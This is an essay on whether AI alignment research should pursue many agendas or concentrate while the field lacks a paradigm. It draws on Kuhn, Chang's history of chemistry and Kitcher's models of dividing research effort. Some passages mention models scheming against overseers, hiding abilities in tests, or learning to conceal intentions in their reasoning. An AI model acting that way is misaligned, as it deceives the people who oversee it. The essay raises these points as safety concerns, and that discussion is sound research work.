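# Many Research Agendas or a Few: How AI Alignment Should Spread Its Effort While It Lacks a Paradigm

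## What a paradigm is and what alignment lacks

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The worry that thinking machines might escape human control goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951, but the phrase "AI alignment" dates only from about 2016, and its meaning has since broadened. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the current uses into three. In much of the machine-learning literature, a model is aligned if it does the task its user set, so a chatbot that makes up facts is to that extent misaligned. Researchers concerned with society ask whether a system, as people actually use it, makes harmful trends such as polarisation worse. The people who named the field were concerned with a more drastic failure, in which a very capable system pursues its own goals and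 takes control away from humans.

How research effort is spread is a pressing matter mostly because people fear that last outcome. Few think today's models are close to it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models improve on several measures of alignment as they get more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The systems that cause the most concern do not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them. Researchers have to guess what those systems will be like, and their guesses differ.

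These different guesses lead to different agendas, which are research programmes with their own picture of the problem, methods and route to a solution. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dozens of them. The review is best treated as a rough guide, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, complained of paper titles that looked machine-invented. Four of the agendas it lists are enough to show how much their starting points differ.

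*Iterative alignment* scores a trained model's outputs and adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that score better more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgments. In others, an AI does the scoring, often using written principles.

*Interpretability* researchers look inside the model instead of judging it by its outputs. The more ambitious ones want to break a network into parts and work out what each part computes, while others settle for lightweight tools, such as ones that might detect a hidden goal.

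Researchers in *agent foundations* try to define agency, optimisation and similar notions mathematically. They hope the results will help align an AI far more capable than any human.

*Brain-like AGI safety* studies how hardwired circuits in the human brain help produce people's social and moral instincts. It concerns AI that would use a form of reinforcement learning nobody has invented yet.

Some of these agendas are compatible. For example, a company can train a model on human feedback and also study its internals. Agendas are incompatible when their assumptions cannot all be true, or when their recommendations work against each other. Iterative alignment makes most sense if dangerous AI develops from present models in modest steps. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our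 models". But if the AI that matters turns out to be a new kind of brain-like learner, much of what developers learn from today's chatbots may not carry over. Researchers who focus on brain-like AI will have studied the wrong kind of system if it turns out to be a bigger chatbot instead.

Clashes between recommendations are easier to overlook. Jha and colleagues give an example in which two camps may disagree, though both would call their work alignment. Anyone who wants reliable or socially harmless AI will want models to make up fewer facts. Someone who fears a takeover may object that this improvement also makes the model more competent, and so better able, if it has bad aims, to scheme against its overseers or hide its abilities in a test. On that view, the improvement may be a step backwards unless specific countermeasures come with it.

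### Kuhn's account of how a science begins

The vocabulary for this situation comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" more narrowly than people do now, when it can mean almost any outlook. In the book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, a paradigm begins with a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that later researchers accept as a model of how to work. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. The followers then share concepts, methods and model solutions, which they use to decide which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. A field is preparadigmatic when it has no paradigm yet and its rival schools therefore disagree about foundations.

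Optics had no paradigm before Newton. One school took light to be particles coming off bodies, another a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another an interaction of the medium with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best, and either added special explanations for the rest or left them for later. Because they shared no common beliefs, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they argued with the other schools as much as they examined nature. Kuhn thinks they were scientists and that Newton drew on what they had found, but he calls the sum of their efforts "something less than science".

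Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group held that attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing were fundamental, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group considered repulsion equally fundamental. Both had trouble explaining conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. This explained conduction, but they had trouble explaining many of the attractions and repulsions.

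The fluid theory was therefore not an obvious winner. But if electricity is a fluid, it might be possible to bottle it, and several of the theory's adherents tried. Their attempts led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring nature at random would have discovered it. Electricians then had to explain how the jar worked, and Benjamin Franklin's success in doing so was the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory. His version became the paradigm even though it could not quite explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In Kuhn's view, a first paradigm generally wins because it does better than its competitors on a few problems that practitioners as a group have come to recognise as acute, even if it leaves other problems unsolved.

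Kuhn calls the next stage normal science, in which researchers take the foundations for granted and work out the details. For example, people had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found the law of electrical attraction with an apparatus built to measure the force between point charges. Kuhn argues that nobody could have designed it without already believing that each particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Because electrical researchers shared this belief, Coulomb knew what to measure, and they could report their results to one another in short articles without arguing about first principles each time.

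A paradigm also narrows research. Researchers in normal science often fail to see phenomena that do not fit, and they are often intolerant of new theories. Most members of the older schools convert or die out, and the profession stops reading the rest. Kuhn thinks the narrowness is worthwhile because it forces people to study a small part of nature in a depth they would never otherwise attempt, and because it relaxes once the paradigm stops working. Unsolved anomalies then build into a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. The process is slow. Kuhn calls the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous", and he estimates that electricians could first take their foundations for granted somewhere between 1740 and 1780.

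### What people mean when they call alignment preparadigmatic

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page by the agent foundations group Dovetail, gives the term's usual meaning: alignment researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. The page adds that there is rough agreement on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. Researchers lack a clear way to pose them, which is why so much of Dovetail's work consists of looking for definitions. Elsewhere people use the term more loosely. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, an online forum discussion, suspects that those who use it share no precise idea of what it means and that most have not read Kuhn.

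Still, the field visibly lacks a common standard for what counts as a contribution. In *An alignment journal* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field, called "AI Alignment" a "broad and often contested label", and complained that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers anywhere. They consider machine-learning conferences a poor fit for careful work that does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark. Their journal, now open for submissions, seeks claims that would still matter if every particular model, dataset and benchmark vanished. Its editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with papers on unprincipled training techniques evaluated mainly by performance, though a machine-learning conference could consider the same papers exemplary.

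The new journal is only weak evidence that a paradigm is on its way. Kuhn observed that specialist journals usually arrive with a field's first paradigm, but he made an exception for fields such as medicine and technology, which exist to meet an outside need, and alignment is plausibly one of these. He also noticed that journals and societies had lately acquired a prestige of their own, so researchers might want them whether or not their field had settled anything. The journal's senior editors also come from quite different agendas. For example, Vanessa Kosoy looks for provable guarantees about idealised agents, while Daniel Murfet studies how neural networks develop during training.

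There is more agreement on which problems deserve attention. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting that May, lists top-priority research problems. The UK AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, states its aims as two questions in *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. An agent-foundations theorist and an engineer who works on human feedback could both accept these aims and agree on very little else. With a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, they would also agree on what an answer looks like.

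Not everyone agrees that every part of the field is preparadigmatic. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argues that the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer networks has always had a paradigm, because it took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience. For example, researchers find out what an artificial neuron responds to by looking for the inputs that excite it most, which is essentially what the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. Sharkey has some reservations about this inheritance, and he accepts that the same work could fairly be called preparadigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. His claim also concerns only one agenda among dozens. Many who consider alignment as a whole preparadigmatic infer that the field should back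 many agendas and resist early consensus, and we can ask whether that follows without first deciding whether the label is right.

### Breadth, depth and the time available

Any field with more ideas than researchers must choose between exploring, which means trying options to learn their value, and exploiting, which means using the option that now looks best. A funder explores by paying someone for two years to develop an agenda that has produced nothing so far. Hiring one more engineer to improve RLHF is closer to exploiting. The field's effort is already unevenly spread. The *Shallow review* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, most of them employed by industry.

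Exploration is useful only if there is time left to apply what it teaches, so forecasts of AI progress matter. People with short timelines believe that AI able to transform the world will arrive within a few years. The Transformer article in which Leike speaks of incremental safeguards also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, still fears there is not enough time. Forecasters cannot settle the matter. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of their work, they disagree so much about what intelligence is and what counts as evidence that forecasting itself looks preparadigmatic. The review advises preparing for a range of outcomes, which for alignment would mean a range of deadlines.

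Pluralism is the policy of deliberately pursuing several agendas at once, and concentration is the policy of putting most effort into one or a few. A field whose effort is scattered only because nobody coordinates it is not pluralist in this sense. Both terms describe the field as a whole, so a pluralist field can consist entirely of single-minded researchers, as eighteenth-century electrical research more or less did. The experimenters who tried to bottle electricity did so because they thought it was a fluid, not because they wanted to spread their effort across theories.

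## The argument from no paradigm to many agendas

People who call alignment preparadigmatic often go straight on to say that it needs more agendas. Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, takes the step in one line of a memo: the field is preparadigmatic, so "we need more plans, especially for the worst case". Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, and wrote the memo as a list of points to discuss. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

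1. Nobody has shown that any agenda will work on the AI systems that matter.
2. Nobody can rank the agendas with confidence.
3. The agendas' failures are not fully correlated, so some may succeed where others fail.
4. More money yields more distinct agendas.
5. The field can recognise a winner in time to use it.
6. Therefore the field should spread its effort and delay consensus.

Few alignment researchers would dispute premise 1, since the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. But premise 1 alone does not favour breadth. A field with one promising idea and nine hopeless ones would have no proven agenda, yet it should put nearly all its effort into the promising one.

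That is why the argument also needs premise 2. Anyone who wants to back only the most promising agendas must think they can identify them. "The case for concentrating when time is short" covers their reasons, and "How frontier labs have divided their alignment work" covers the rankings that companies act on.

Without premise 3, extra agendas give little protection against failure. For example, ten agendas might all assume that dangerous AI will closely resemble today's chatbots. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may fail together. The arithmetic is in "When spreading effort beats a single bet".

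Premise 4 is partly about people. Kidd thinks the shortage is of research leads, who can take charge of a threat model and a plan for addressing it. Engineers are easier to train and hire, but a new engineer usually needs an existing agenda to join. The section "How funders and training programmes have tried to buy breadth" covers the evidence on what funding has produced.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but a correct agenda does little good if nobody can tell it from the others before somebody builds a dangerous system. "How long a research community should keep exploring" examines this problem with formal models, and "Running rival approaches in parallel against a deadline" looks at projects that had to choose by a deadline.

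The conclusion also combines two policies, either of which could be adopted without the other. Researchers could all agree on which agenda is most likely to succeed and still back others in case it fails. They could also disagree about everything while most of the money goes to one agenda because the companies with the most to spend favour it.

### From Krakovna to OpenAI

Victoria Krakovna made this argument as early as 2017, in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Because nobody knew what design or objectives advanced AI would have, she wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would probably be right.

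The most important of these assumptions is about how similar future AI will be to present AI. If a future system learns by reinforcement, for example, it may game its reward as present systems do, but more cleverly, and researchers can start on the problem now by testing present systems. If future AI will be very different, researchers have more reason to work out from first principles how to design a safe system. Krakovna's other assumptions were about whether it is better to define a goal directly or have the AI learn it from human feedback, and whether an advanced AI will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts that can check one another. She then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were working on, such as the assumption that an advanced AI will have separate parts.

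She judged a line of research by whether it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She considered the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations, somewhat controversial but quite useful, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. By this test, a funder can have good reason to support work that is probably mistaken. She also suggested that grantmakers might hold a lottery among the proposals that pass a quality check.

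The test depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and it does not tell a funder how much to spend on each assumption. Her list is also partly out of date. None of her examples is a large language model, the kind of system most alignment research now studies. She did tell people to look out for unknown unknowns, but funders can only direct money to assumptions that somebody has thought of. But one method on her list, which researchers had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, was an early form of RLHF.

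OpenAI makes much the same argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its 2026 announcement of a grant to outside researchers. It argues that fundamental breakthroughs in AI could change the alignment problem, so somebody should do "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models grow. OpenAI devotes much of its own effort to methods that it hopes will keep pace with its models, and looks to independent researchers for more of the exploration. This division of labour is consistent with pluralism across the field. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI would recognise a good outside idea and adopt it in time, so it does not support premise 5.

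Kidd also argues for breadth from short timelines, which people usually cite as a reason to concentrate. The existing teams may not have time to do everything in sequence, so Kidd wants more teams working in parallel. By itself this supports more teams, not more agendas, since twenty teams could all work on RLHF. To support more agendas, Kidd adds that the teams should not all fail in the same way.

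### What there should be many of

"Many agendas" can mean several things. In *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, Adam Shimi (2022) separates four levels at which research can be pluralist. He pictures pieces of evidence as objects scattered through a space, some of them concentrated in rich veins that researchers can mine. Whether pluralism helps depends on how the evidence is distributed.

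| Level | What there are several of | When it pays | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Methods and ideas used by one researcher or tradition | The evidence is scattered, with no rich vein to mine | For: archaeology. Against: Einstein and Boltzmann |
| Approach | Attacks on a problem that everyone states in the same way | There is evidence in more than one place | For: electrolysis. Against: Newtonian mechanics |
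| Operationalization | Ways of making the problem concrete | Several ways are productive, even if one is better | For: the formula of water. Against: comparative linguistics |
| Problem | Problems | Evidence about one problem bears on the other | Shimi has no clear case of success |

The archaeological example is a double burial that excavators discovered in the Maya city of Tikal in 2004. Researchers reconstructed a human sacrifice from the state of the bones, isotopes that indicated where the victims came from, missionaries' reports, oral traditions, buildings and images. No single source would have been enough. Einstein and Boltzmann, by contrast, had a few powerful principles to follow and needed fewer tools.

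Shimi expects pluralism to help most at the levels of approach and operationalization. The choice between iterative alignment and brain-like AGI safety is one of operationalization, because it depends on what kind of AI a researcher assumes. Shimi thinks such assumptions are dangerous when everyone shares them, because people absorb them so thoroughly that they stop noticing them.

He is much warier of pluralism about the problem itself. If a field has many problems to choose from, researchers will drift towards the easier ones. He calls this "Avoiding The Hard Bit", a phrase he borrows from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The drift may not matter in a science where researchers want to learn whatever they can, but alignment researchers have one particular problem to solve.

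The four levels make the argument more precise, but the criteria are hard to use in advance, because researchers have to look for evidence before they can know whether it is concentrated in one place or spread across several. Shimi says that making the model usable for a field like alignment is still a massive task. He also deliberately ignores money, psychology and the number of available researchers so that he can ask what an ideal strategy would be, so his case does not support premise 4.

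### Two puzzles in nineteenth-century chemistry

Shimi's main evidence comes from *Is Water H2O?* (2012), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle ran an electric current through water. Oxygen came off at the wire connected to the battery's positive pole and hydrogen at the other. This looked like proof that water is a compound and that electricity splits it. But if the current was breaking up each water molecule, it was hard to explain why the two gases came off at separate wires, which could be inches apart.

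Johann Wilhelm Ritter answered that water was an element, so the current was not splitting it. In his view, water combined with positive electricity to make oxygen and with negative electricity to make hydrogen, so each gas appeared where its kind of electricity entered. According to Schummer's (2013) review of the book, Chang considers this to have been the more plausible reading of the experiment at the time.

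Chemists who still thought water was a compound had three replies. Gaspard Monge supposed that the current drew one constituent out of the water around each wire and left an excess of the other. Another theory was that electricity split a water molecule, released one part as gas and carried the other part unseen to the far wire. Theodor Grotthuss imagined a chain of water molecules lined up between the wires like little magnets. The negative wire took a hydrogen particle from the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind took a hydrogen particle from the next molecule, and so on down the chain.

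None of these accounts was fully convincing, and electrochemists did not settle on one. They suppressed Ritter's view but mostly tolerated the others. The answer came in the 1880s from Svante Arrhenius, who drew on three systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius supplied the idea of charged particles, or ions. Michael Faraday had weakened the dominance of explanations based on electrostatic attraction, and Rudolf Clausius had proposed that some molecules split spontaneously. The current acts on ions already in the water, so the two gases need not come from the same molecule. Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have reached this answer by the same path if any one of the three systems had had a monopoly.

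Chang's other puzzle is the formula of water. Chemists could measure that water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but they could not count atoms. Suppose a molecule has *m* hydrogen atoms and *n* oxygen atoms. The measurement then tells us only that

*n* × (weight of an oxygen atom) = 8 × *m* × (weight of a hydrogen atom).

An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8*m*/*n* times as much as a hydrogen atom, which is 8 times if the formula is HO and 16 times if it is H2O. Chemists needed the atomic weights to find the formula, and vice versa. They could pick any consistent set of formulas and weights, and no weighing would refute it.

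Different groups tried to break the circle using combining weights, volumes of gas, electrolysis, the ways atoms could replace one another in compounds, or the geometry of molecules. Each system had its strengths. For example, the one based only on weights was useful in chemical analysis, and the electrical one suited substances that a current separates cleanly. Work on substitution helped chemists develop the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom forms. Valency implied that one oxygen atom holds two hydrogen atoms, and the resulting formulas matched those that other chemists had worked out from volumes. By the 1860s chemists had agreed on essentially the modern formulas.

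The match between systems was useful because any one system could be consistent and still be wrong, but systems with different assumptions were less likely to produce the same wrong formulas. Alignment researchers cannot check their answers directly either, so they have a similar reason to want several agendas. A conclusion about a model would be more credible if researchers reached it through agendas with different starting points.

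A success story like this shows that pluralism can work, but not how often it does. Shimi himself gives examples of fields that did well without it. Newtonian mechanics made great progress with one approach. Comparative linguists have used a single method to reconstruct many features of Proto-Indo-European, the unwritten ancestor of most European languages, and later evidence has confirmed some of their very specific predictions. To estimate how often pluralism succeeds, we would also have to count the fields in which rival schools multiplied without producing progress.

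The history is also disputed. Schummer agrees that competition between chemists was fruitful, but he thinks Chang exaggerates in dividing them into five distinct systems. If chemists freely mixed methods from these systems, they look more like one community with varied tools than like rival schools.

Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, criticises another case from the same book. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, then abandoned this view for Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. Chang thinks they did so too soon. Kusch replies that they had very good reasons, and that Chang neglects the reasons the converts gave. Richard Kirwan had perhaps the best-developed phlogiston theory of the late 1780s. It implied that hydrogen and oxygen combine to form what we now call carbon dioxide, though Henry Cavendish had already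 obtained water from them. Kirwan conceded defeat in 1791, mainly because he knew of no clear experiment in his favour. Kusch is sympathetic to pluralism in general, and the phlogiston dispute does not undermine what Chang writes about electrolysis. But it does suggest that a field can sometimes agree early and be right, so a policy of delaying every consensus would delay good ones too.

In Krakovna's version of the portfolio argument, each agenda is a bet that its assumptions are right, but in Chang's two chemistry cases no system won outright, and chemists succeeded by combining parts of several. Kusch lists both kinds of benefit in Chang's account: hedging, which comes from tolerating rivals, and integration, which comes from interacting with them. Hedging requires only that rival agendas exist, while integration also requires researchers to read and borrow from one another, which they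 may not do just because a funder has paid for more agendas.

The electrolysis puzzle also took more than eighty years to solve, and the chemists had no deadline. They tolerated the rivals they already had, which is some support for delaying consensus but little evidence about whether funding new agendas will produce good ones.

### Whether the lack of a paradigm is a reason for breadth

Kuhn does not much support the pluralist either. He describes rival schools but does not recommend creating more of them. Since a first paradigm comes from one school's achievement, one could just as easily infer that alignment should find the school closest to such an achievement and give it most of the money.

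A pluralist can reply that "preparadigmatic" was only ever shorthand for premises 1 and 2. Kuhn's history even offers some support for hedging, since the school that produced the Leyden jar was not an obvious favourite, and a funder who backed only the leading school around 1740 might have missed it. The reply is fair, but it means that calling alignment preparadigmatic adds no evidence for the premises, which have to be argued for directly. With or without a paradigm, a field can have a clear favourite or many equally good guesses about what to try next.

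The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa draws a quite different lesson from Kuhn. Since paradigms win by solving problems that rival camps also consider acute, Kwa thinks researchers should identify those problems and solve them with their own methods, so that the work impresses people who doubt the approach behind it. On this view, a field can have plenty of agendas and still lack what it needs most, which is results that persuade outsiders. A funder who rewards novelty may get more agendas without any such results.

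The pluralist can accept most of this. Kwa's test works only if there are rival camps to act as judges, and Kwa grants that researchers need time to develop an approach before it can impress anyone. An approach that never wins may also contribute ideas to one that does, as Kepler's and Galileo's work did to Newton's. It is harder to say what would impress everyone in alignment, because someone who expects advanced AI to be very different from today's models will not be very impressed by a method that works well on them.

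*Disagreements about Alignment*, a post on an online forum, starts from this difficulty. In physics, experiments eventually settled the choice between classical and quantum mechanics, because quantum mechanics could explain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, that classical mechanics could not. Alignment researchers disagree about systems they cannot experiment on yet, and they may have to get the first such system right. Each agenda could therefore make progress by its own standards without anyone learning which agendas rest on sound assumptions. If so, premise 5 is doubtful, because the field will not recognise a winner just by continuing its work.

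The post calls for deliberate work on foundations. Researchers would state their assumptions more clearly, invite others to attack them and perhaps hold conferences about them. Some of this work is possible without advanced AI. For example, the agenda called ambitious value learning would have an AI learn what people really value, and a result by Stuart Armstrong suggests that one of its key assumptions may be false. Results like this could also weaken premise 2, since they let people rank some agendas before anyone can test them.

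The post still favors a variety of research. It supports inventing new agendas and praises Refine, an incubator that Shimi set up for that purpose. It asks researchers to agree on whether an agenda, if it succeeded, would meaningfully help to align an AI of at least human ability. They can settle that without agreeing on which agenda is best. The post also admits that this work has drawbacks. If everyone defers to one influential critic, a good idea may be abandoned, and researchers who examine foundations have less time to look for solutions. Some approaches may be easier to judge after somebody has built them. Even so, the post gives a good reason to narrow the argument's conclusion. Delaying consensus about which agenda is best makes sense if premise 2 is true, but it makes much less sense to delay consensus about what would count as success, since the field will need that to choose between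 agendas.

The position paper by Jha and colleagues, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, raises a different objection. Progress towards one kind of alignment can be a setback for another, whereas the portfolio argument assumes that a failed agenda merely achieves nothing. The paper describes other clashes besides the one over made-up facts. For example, some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train such a model until the reasoning no longer contains anything objectionable. Users may be happier with the result, but the training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intentions. Anyone worried about a takeover would then have lost a warning sign. Similarly, a model with better access to facts may be less inclined to flatter a deluded user, but it may also be better at working out its own situation,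 which could help it scheme.

Jha and colleagues do not discuss how to divide funding, but it follows that a funder who supports every kind of alignment may be paying for projects that partly undo each other. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Jha and colleagues list as an open question how much work that stops models from making up facts also improves abilities useful for scheming. They accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several goals at once, but they doubt that this is generally true. Even outside audits, which almost everyone supports, can test for the wrong thing, such as demographic bias when the concern is whether a model can copy itself.

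The pluralist can reply that most of these conflicts are between people trying to solve different problems, and Shimi had already warned against pluralism about which problem to solve. A funder who cares about takeover can keep that problem fixed and still support many approaches to it. The pluralist can also reply that incompatible recommendations do harm only when somebody acts on them, so a funder can pay for research on two methods and a company can then use one.

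The second reply works better for theory than for practical techniques. If researchers publish a way to make models more reliable, companies will probably adopt it whether or not other alignment researchers approve. Kidd's memo makes the related point that much of the work ready to start now is "dual-use" and involves complicated trade-offs. So even a funder with a single problem in mind must also assume that the agendas in the portfolio will not undo one another's work.

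## When spreading effort beats a single bet

Even if a funder finds agendas that do not undo one another's work, each researcher who joins one is unavailable to the others. Much of the later work on this trade-off starts from the model in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

Kitcher tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so every chemist uses them. Only model-building would have worked, and the chemists never find the structure. Each of them judged the evidence correctly and chose the method with the better odds, but the community needed somebody to ask where one more chemist would help most.

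To put the community's question in numbers, Kitcher gives each method a success function *p*(*n*), which is the chance that the method delivers an answer if *n* people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody does. It rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling, because a method may fail however many people try it. Suppose there are *N* people, of whom *n* use method 1 and the rest use method 2. The chance that at least one method succeeds is

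*p*₁(*n*) + *p*₂(*N* − *n*) − (the chance that both succeed).

Without the last term, we would count the cases where both succeed twice. Kitcher sets it to zero to simplify the algebra, which amounts to assuming that the two methods never both work. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently of each other, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

or one minus the chance that both fail. The best division of labour is whichever *n* makes the total largest.

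The answer depends on the shape of the success functions. One shape Kitcher considers is *p*(*n*) = *c*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *c* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Each newcomer then adds less than the one before. If the methods never both work, the best number of people for method 1 is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *c*₁ − ln *c*₂) / 2*k*,

and the community should divide whenever ln *c*₁ − ln *c*₂ is less than *kN*. In words, dividing tends to pay if there are plenty of people, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or if they are close in promise.

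Kitcher's other curve is S-shaped. A method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people, then its chances of success rise steeply and level off. If the community has enough people to bring both methods to the point where their chances level off, it should divide. If it has too few to bring even one method that far, a single bet is better under Kitcher's model, and everyone should join the more promising method.

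### Twenty researchers and two agendas

A small example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose there are 20 researchers and two agendas, and an agenda with *n* researchers succeeds with probability *p*(*n*) = *c*(1 − e^(−0.1*n*)), where *c* is the highest probability it can reach. Ten researchers give an agenda about 63% of that maximum, and 20 give it about 86%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the success function of any alignment agenda. The agendas succeed or fail independently unless otherwise noted in the table.

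| Assumption | Chance of success with all 20 on one agenda | Chance of success with 10 on each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal promise (*c* = 0.4 for both) | 35% | 44% |
| Unequal promise (*c* = 0.6 and 0.3), and the funder backs the better one | 52% | 50% |
| Unequal promise, and the funder cannot tell which is better | 39% | 50% |
| Equal promise, but both need the same uncertain assumption | 35% | 38% |
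| Equal promise, but at most one can work | 35% | 51% |
| Equal promise, but an agenda yields nothing with fewer than 15 people | 35% | 0% |

With two equal agendas, splitting effort helps because returns diminish. The first ten people on an agenda give it a 25% chance of success. Ten more on the same agenda add about 9 points to the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, whereas ten on the other agenda add about 19. If an agenda's chances instead rose in a straight line to 40% with 20 people, an even split would give 36%, compared with 40% for the single bet.

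When one agenda is clearly better, an even split does slightly worse than backing the favourite. The best division, 16 and 4, raises the chance of success only from about 52% to 53%, so a funder who has the ranking right loses almost nothing by concentrating. But if the funder knows that one agenda is twice as promising as the other and has no idea which, picking one at random gives a 39% chance of success on average, while an even split gives 50%. The gain from spreading grows from about one percentage point to eleven only because the funder can no longer tell the agendas apart.

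Splitting effort helps much less when the agendas share an assumption. Suppose both agendas work only if dangerous AI resembles today's chatbots, and that there is a 50% chance it will. To keep each agenda as promising overall as in the first row, let *c* be 0.8 when the assumption holds. An even split now gives 38% instead of 44%, because half the time both agendas fail together.

One project's success can also mean another's failure. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to proceed, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Kitcher's simplified formula then applies, and an even split gives a 51% chance of success. Agendas that rest on incompatible assumptions about future AI may be closest to this case. If so, a funder who wants protection against failure should prefer two such agendas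 to two equally promising ones that share their assumptions.

Splitting does worst in the last row, where an agenda needs 15 people before it produces anything. An even split leaves both agendas too small. A split of 15 and 5 gives 31%, and the five contribute nothing. In a larger field of 40 researchers, putting 20 on each agenda would give 57%, against 39% for all 40 on one.

Without a paradigm, researchers share no standard for what counts as progress and will struggle to rank their agendas, which is a reason to spread effort. But the choice also depends on whether the agendas share an assumption and how many people each one needs, and the lack of a paradigm doesn't determine either. Kuhn's rival schools of electricity could each work with very few experimenters, whereas an alignment agenda that has to train its own large models may need a sizeable team.

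Kitcher's treatment of rival theories also makes ranking central. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that theory 1 and theory 2 are true, with theory 1 slightly ahead and one of the two certainly true. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁. If everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If it divides and manages to settle the question, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. Provided there are enough people to give both theories a proper run, dividing is better when

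*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁,

where *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the left side only has to exceed 2% of *u*₁. With 0.9 and 0.1 it has to exceed 80%. Dividing also looks worse if it is very valuable to have everyone on the right theory immediately, as it might be just before a deadline.

All these calculations depend on people being able to recognise a success. Kitcher stipulates that any answer about the molecule is recognisably right or wrong. He also assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, though he calls this very optimistic. If alignment researchers have no comparable check, a second agenda could also produce a second wrong answer that looks right, and the model does not include this risk.

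The example also fixes the division of effort at the start. Real research communities learn as they go and can drop weaker projects, as in Richard Nelson's aircraft example in "Running rival approaches in parallel against a deadline". "How long a research community should keep exploring" discusses this learning.

### Whether researchers spread themselves out

If researchers spread out well enough on their own, nobody needs pluralism as a policy. Kitcher thought ambition might help spread them out. Suppose there is a prize for finding the molecule's structure, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If a method with *n* chemists succeeds with probability *p*(*n*), each of them has a *p*(*n*)/*n* chance of the prize, so even the best method becomes less attractive as it gets crowded. When a few chemists are enough to bring each method near its maximum chance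 of success, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the methods' promise, and a method twice as promising as its rival gets about two-thirds of them.

Researchers can still get stuck on a popular method if the neglected one needs a critical mass of people. A lone chemist who switches cannot make the neglected method viable, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. In alignment, a funder might do the same by paying for a team instead of a single fellowship.

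Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science already has a reward system that spreads researchers across projects. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, even if others were very close. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that scientists who want credit are drawn to projects that are likely to succeed, but also to projects with fewer competitors, where they have a better chance of being first. Strevens considers the rule especially well suited to problems where successes after the first add little benefit.

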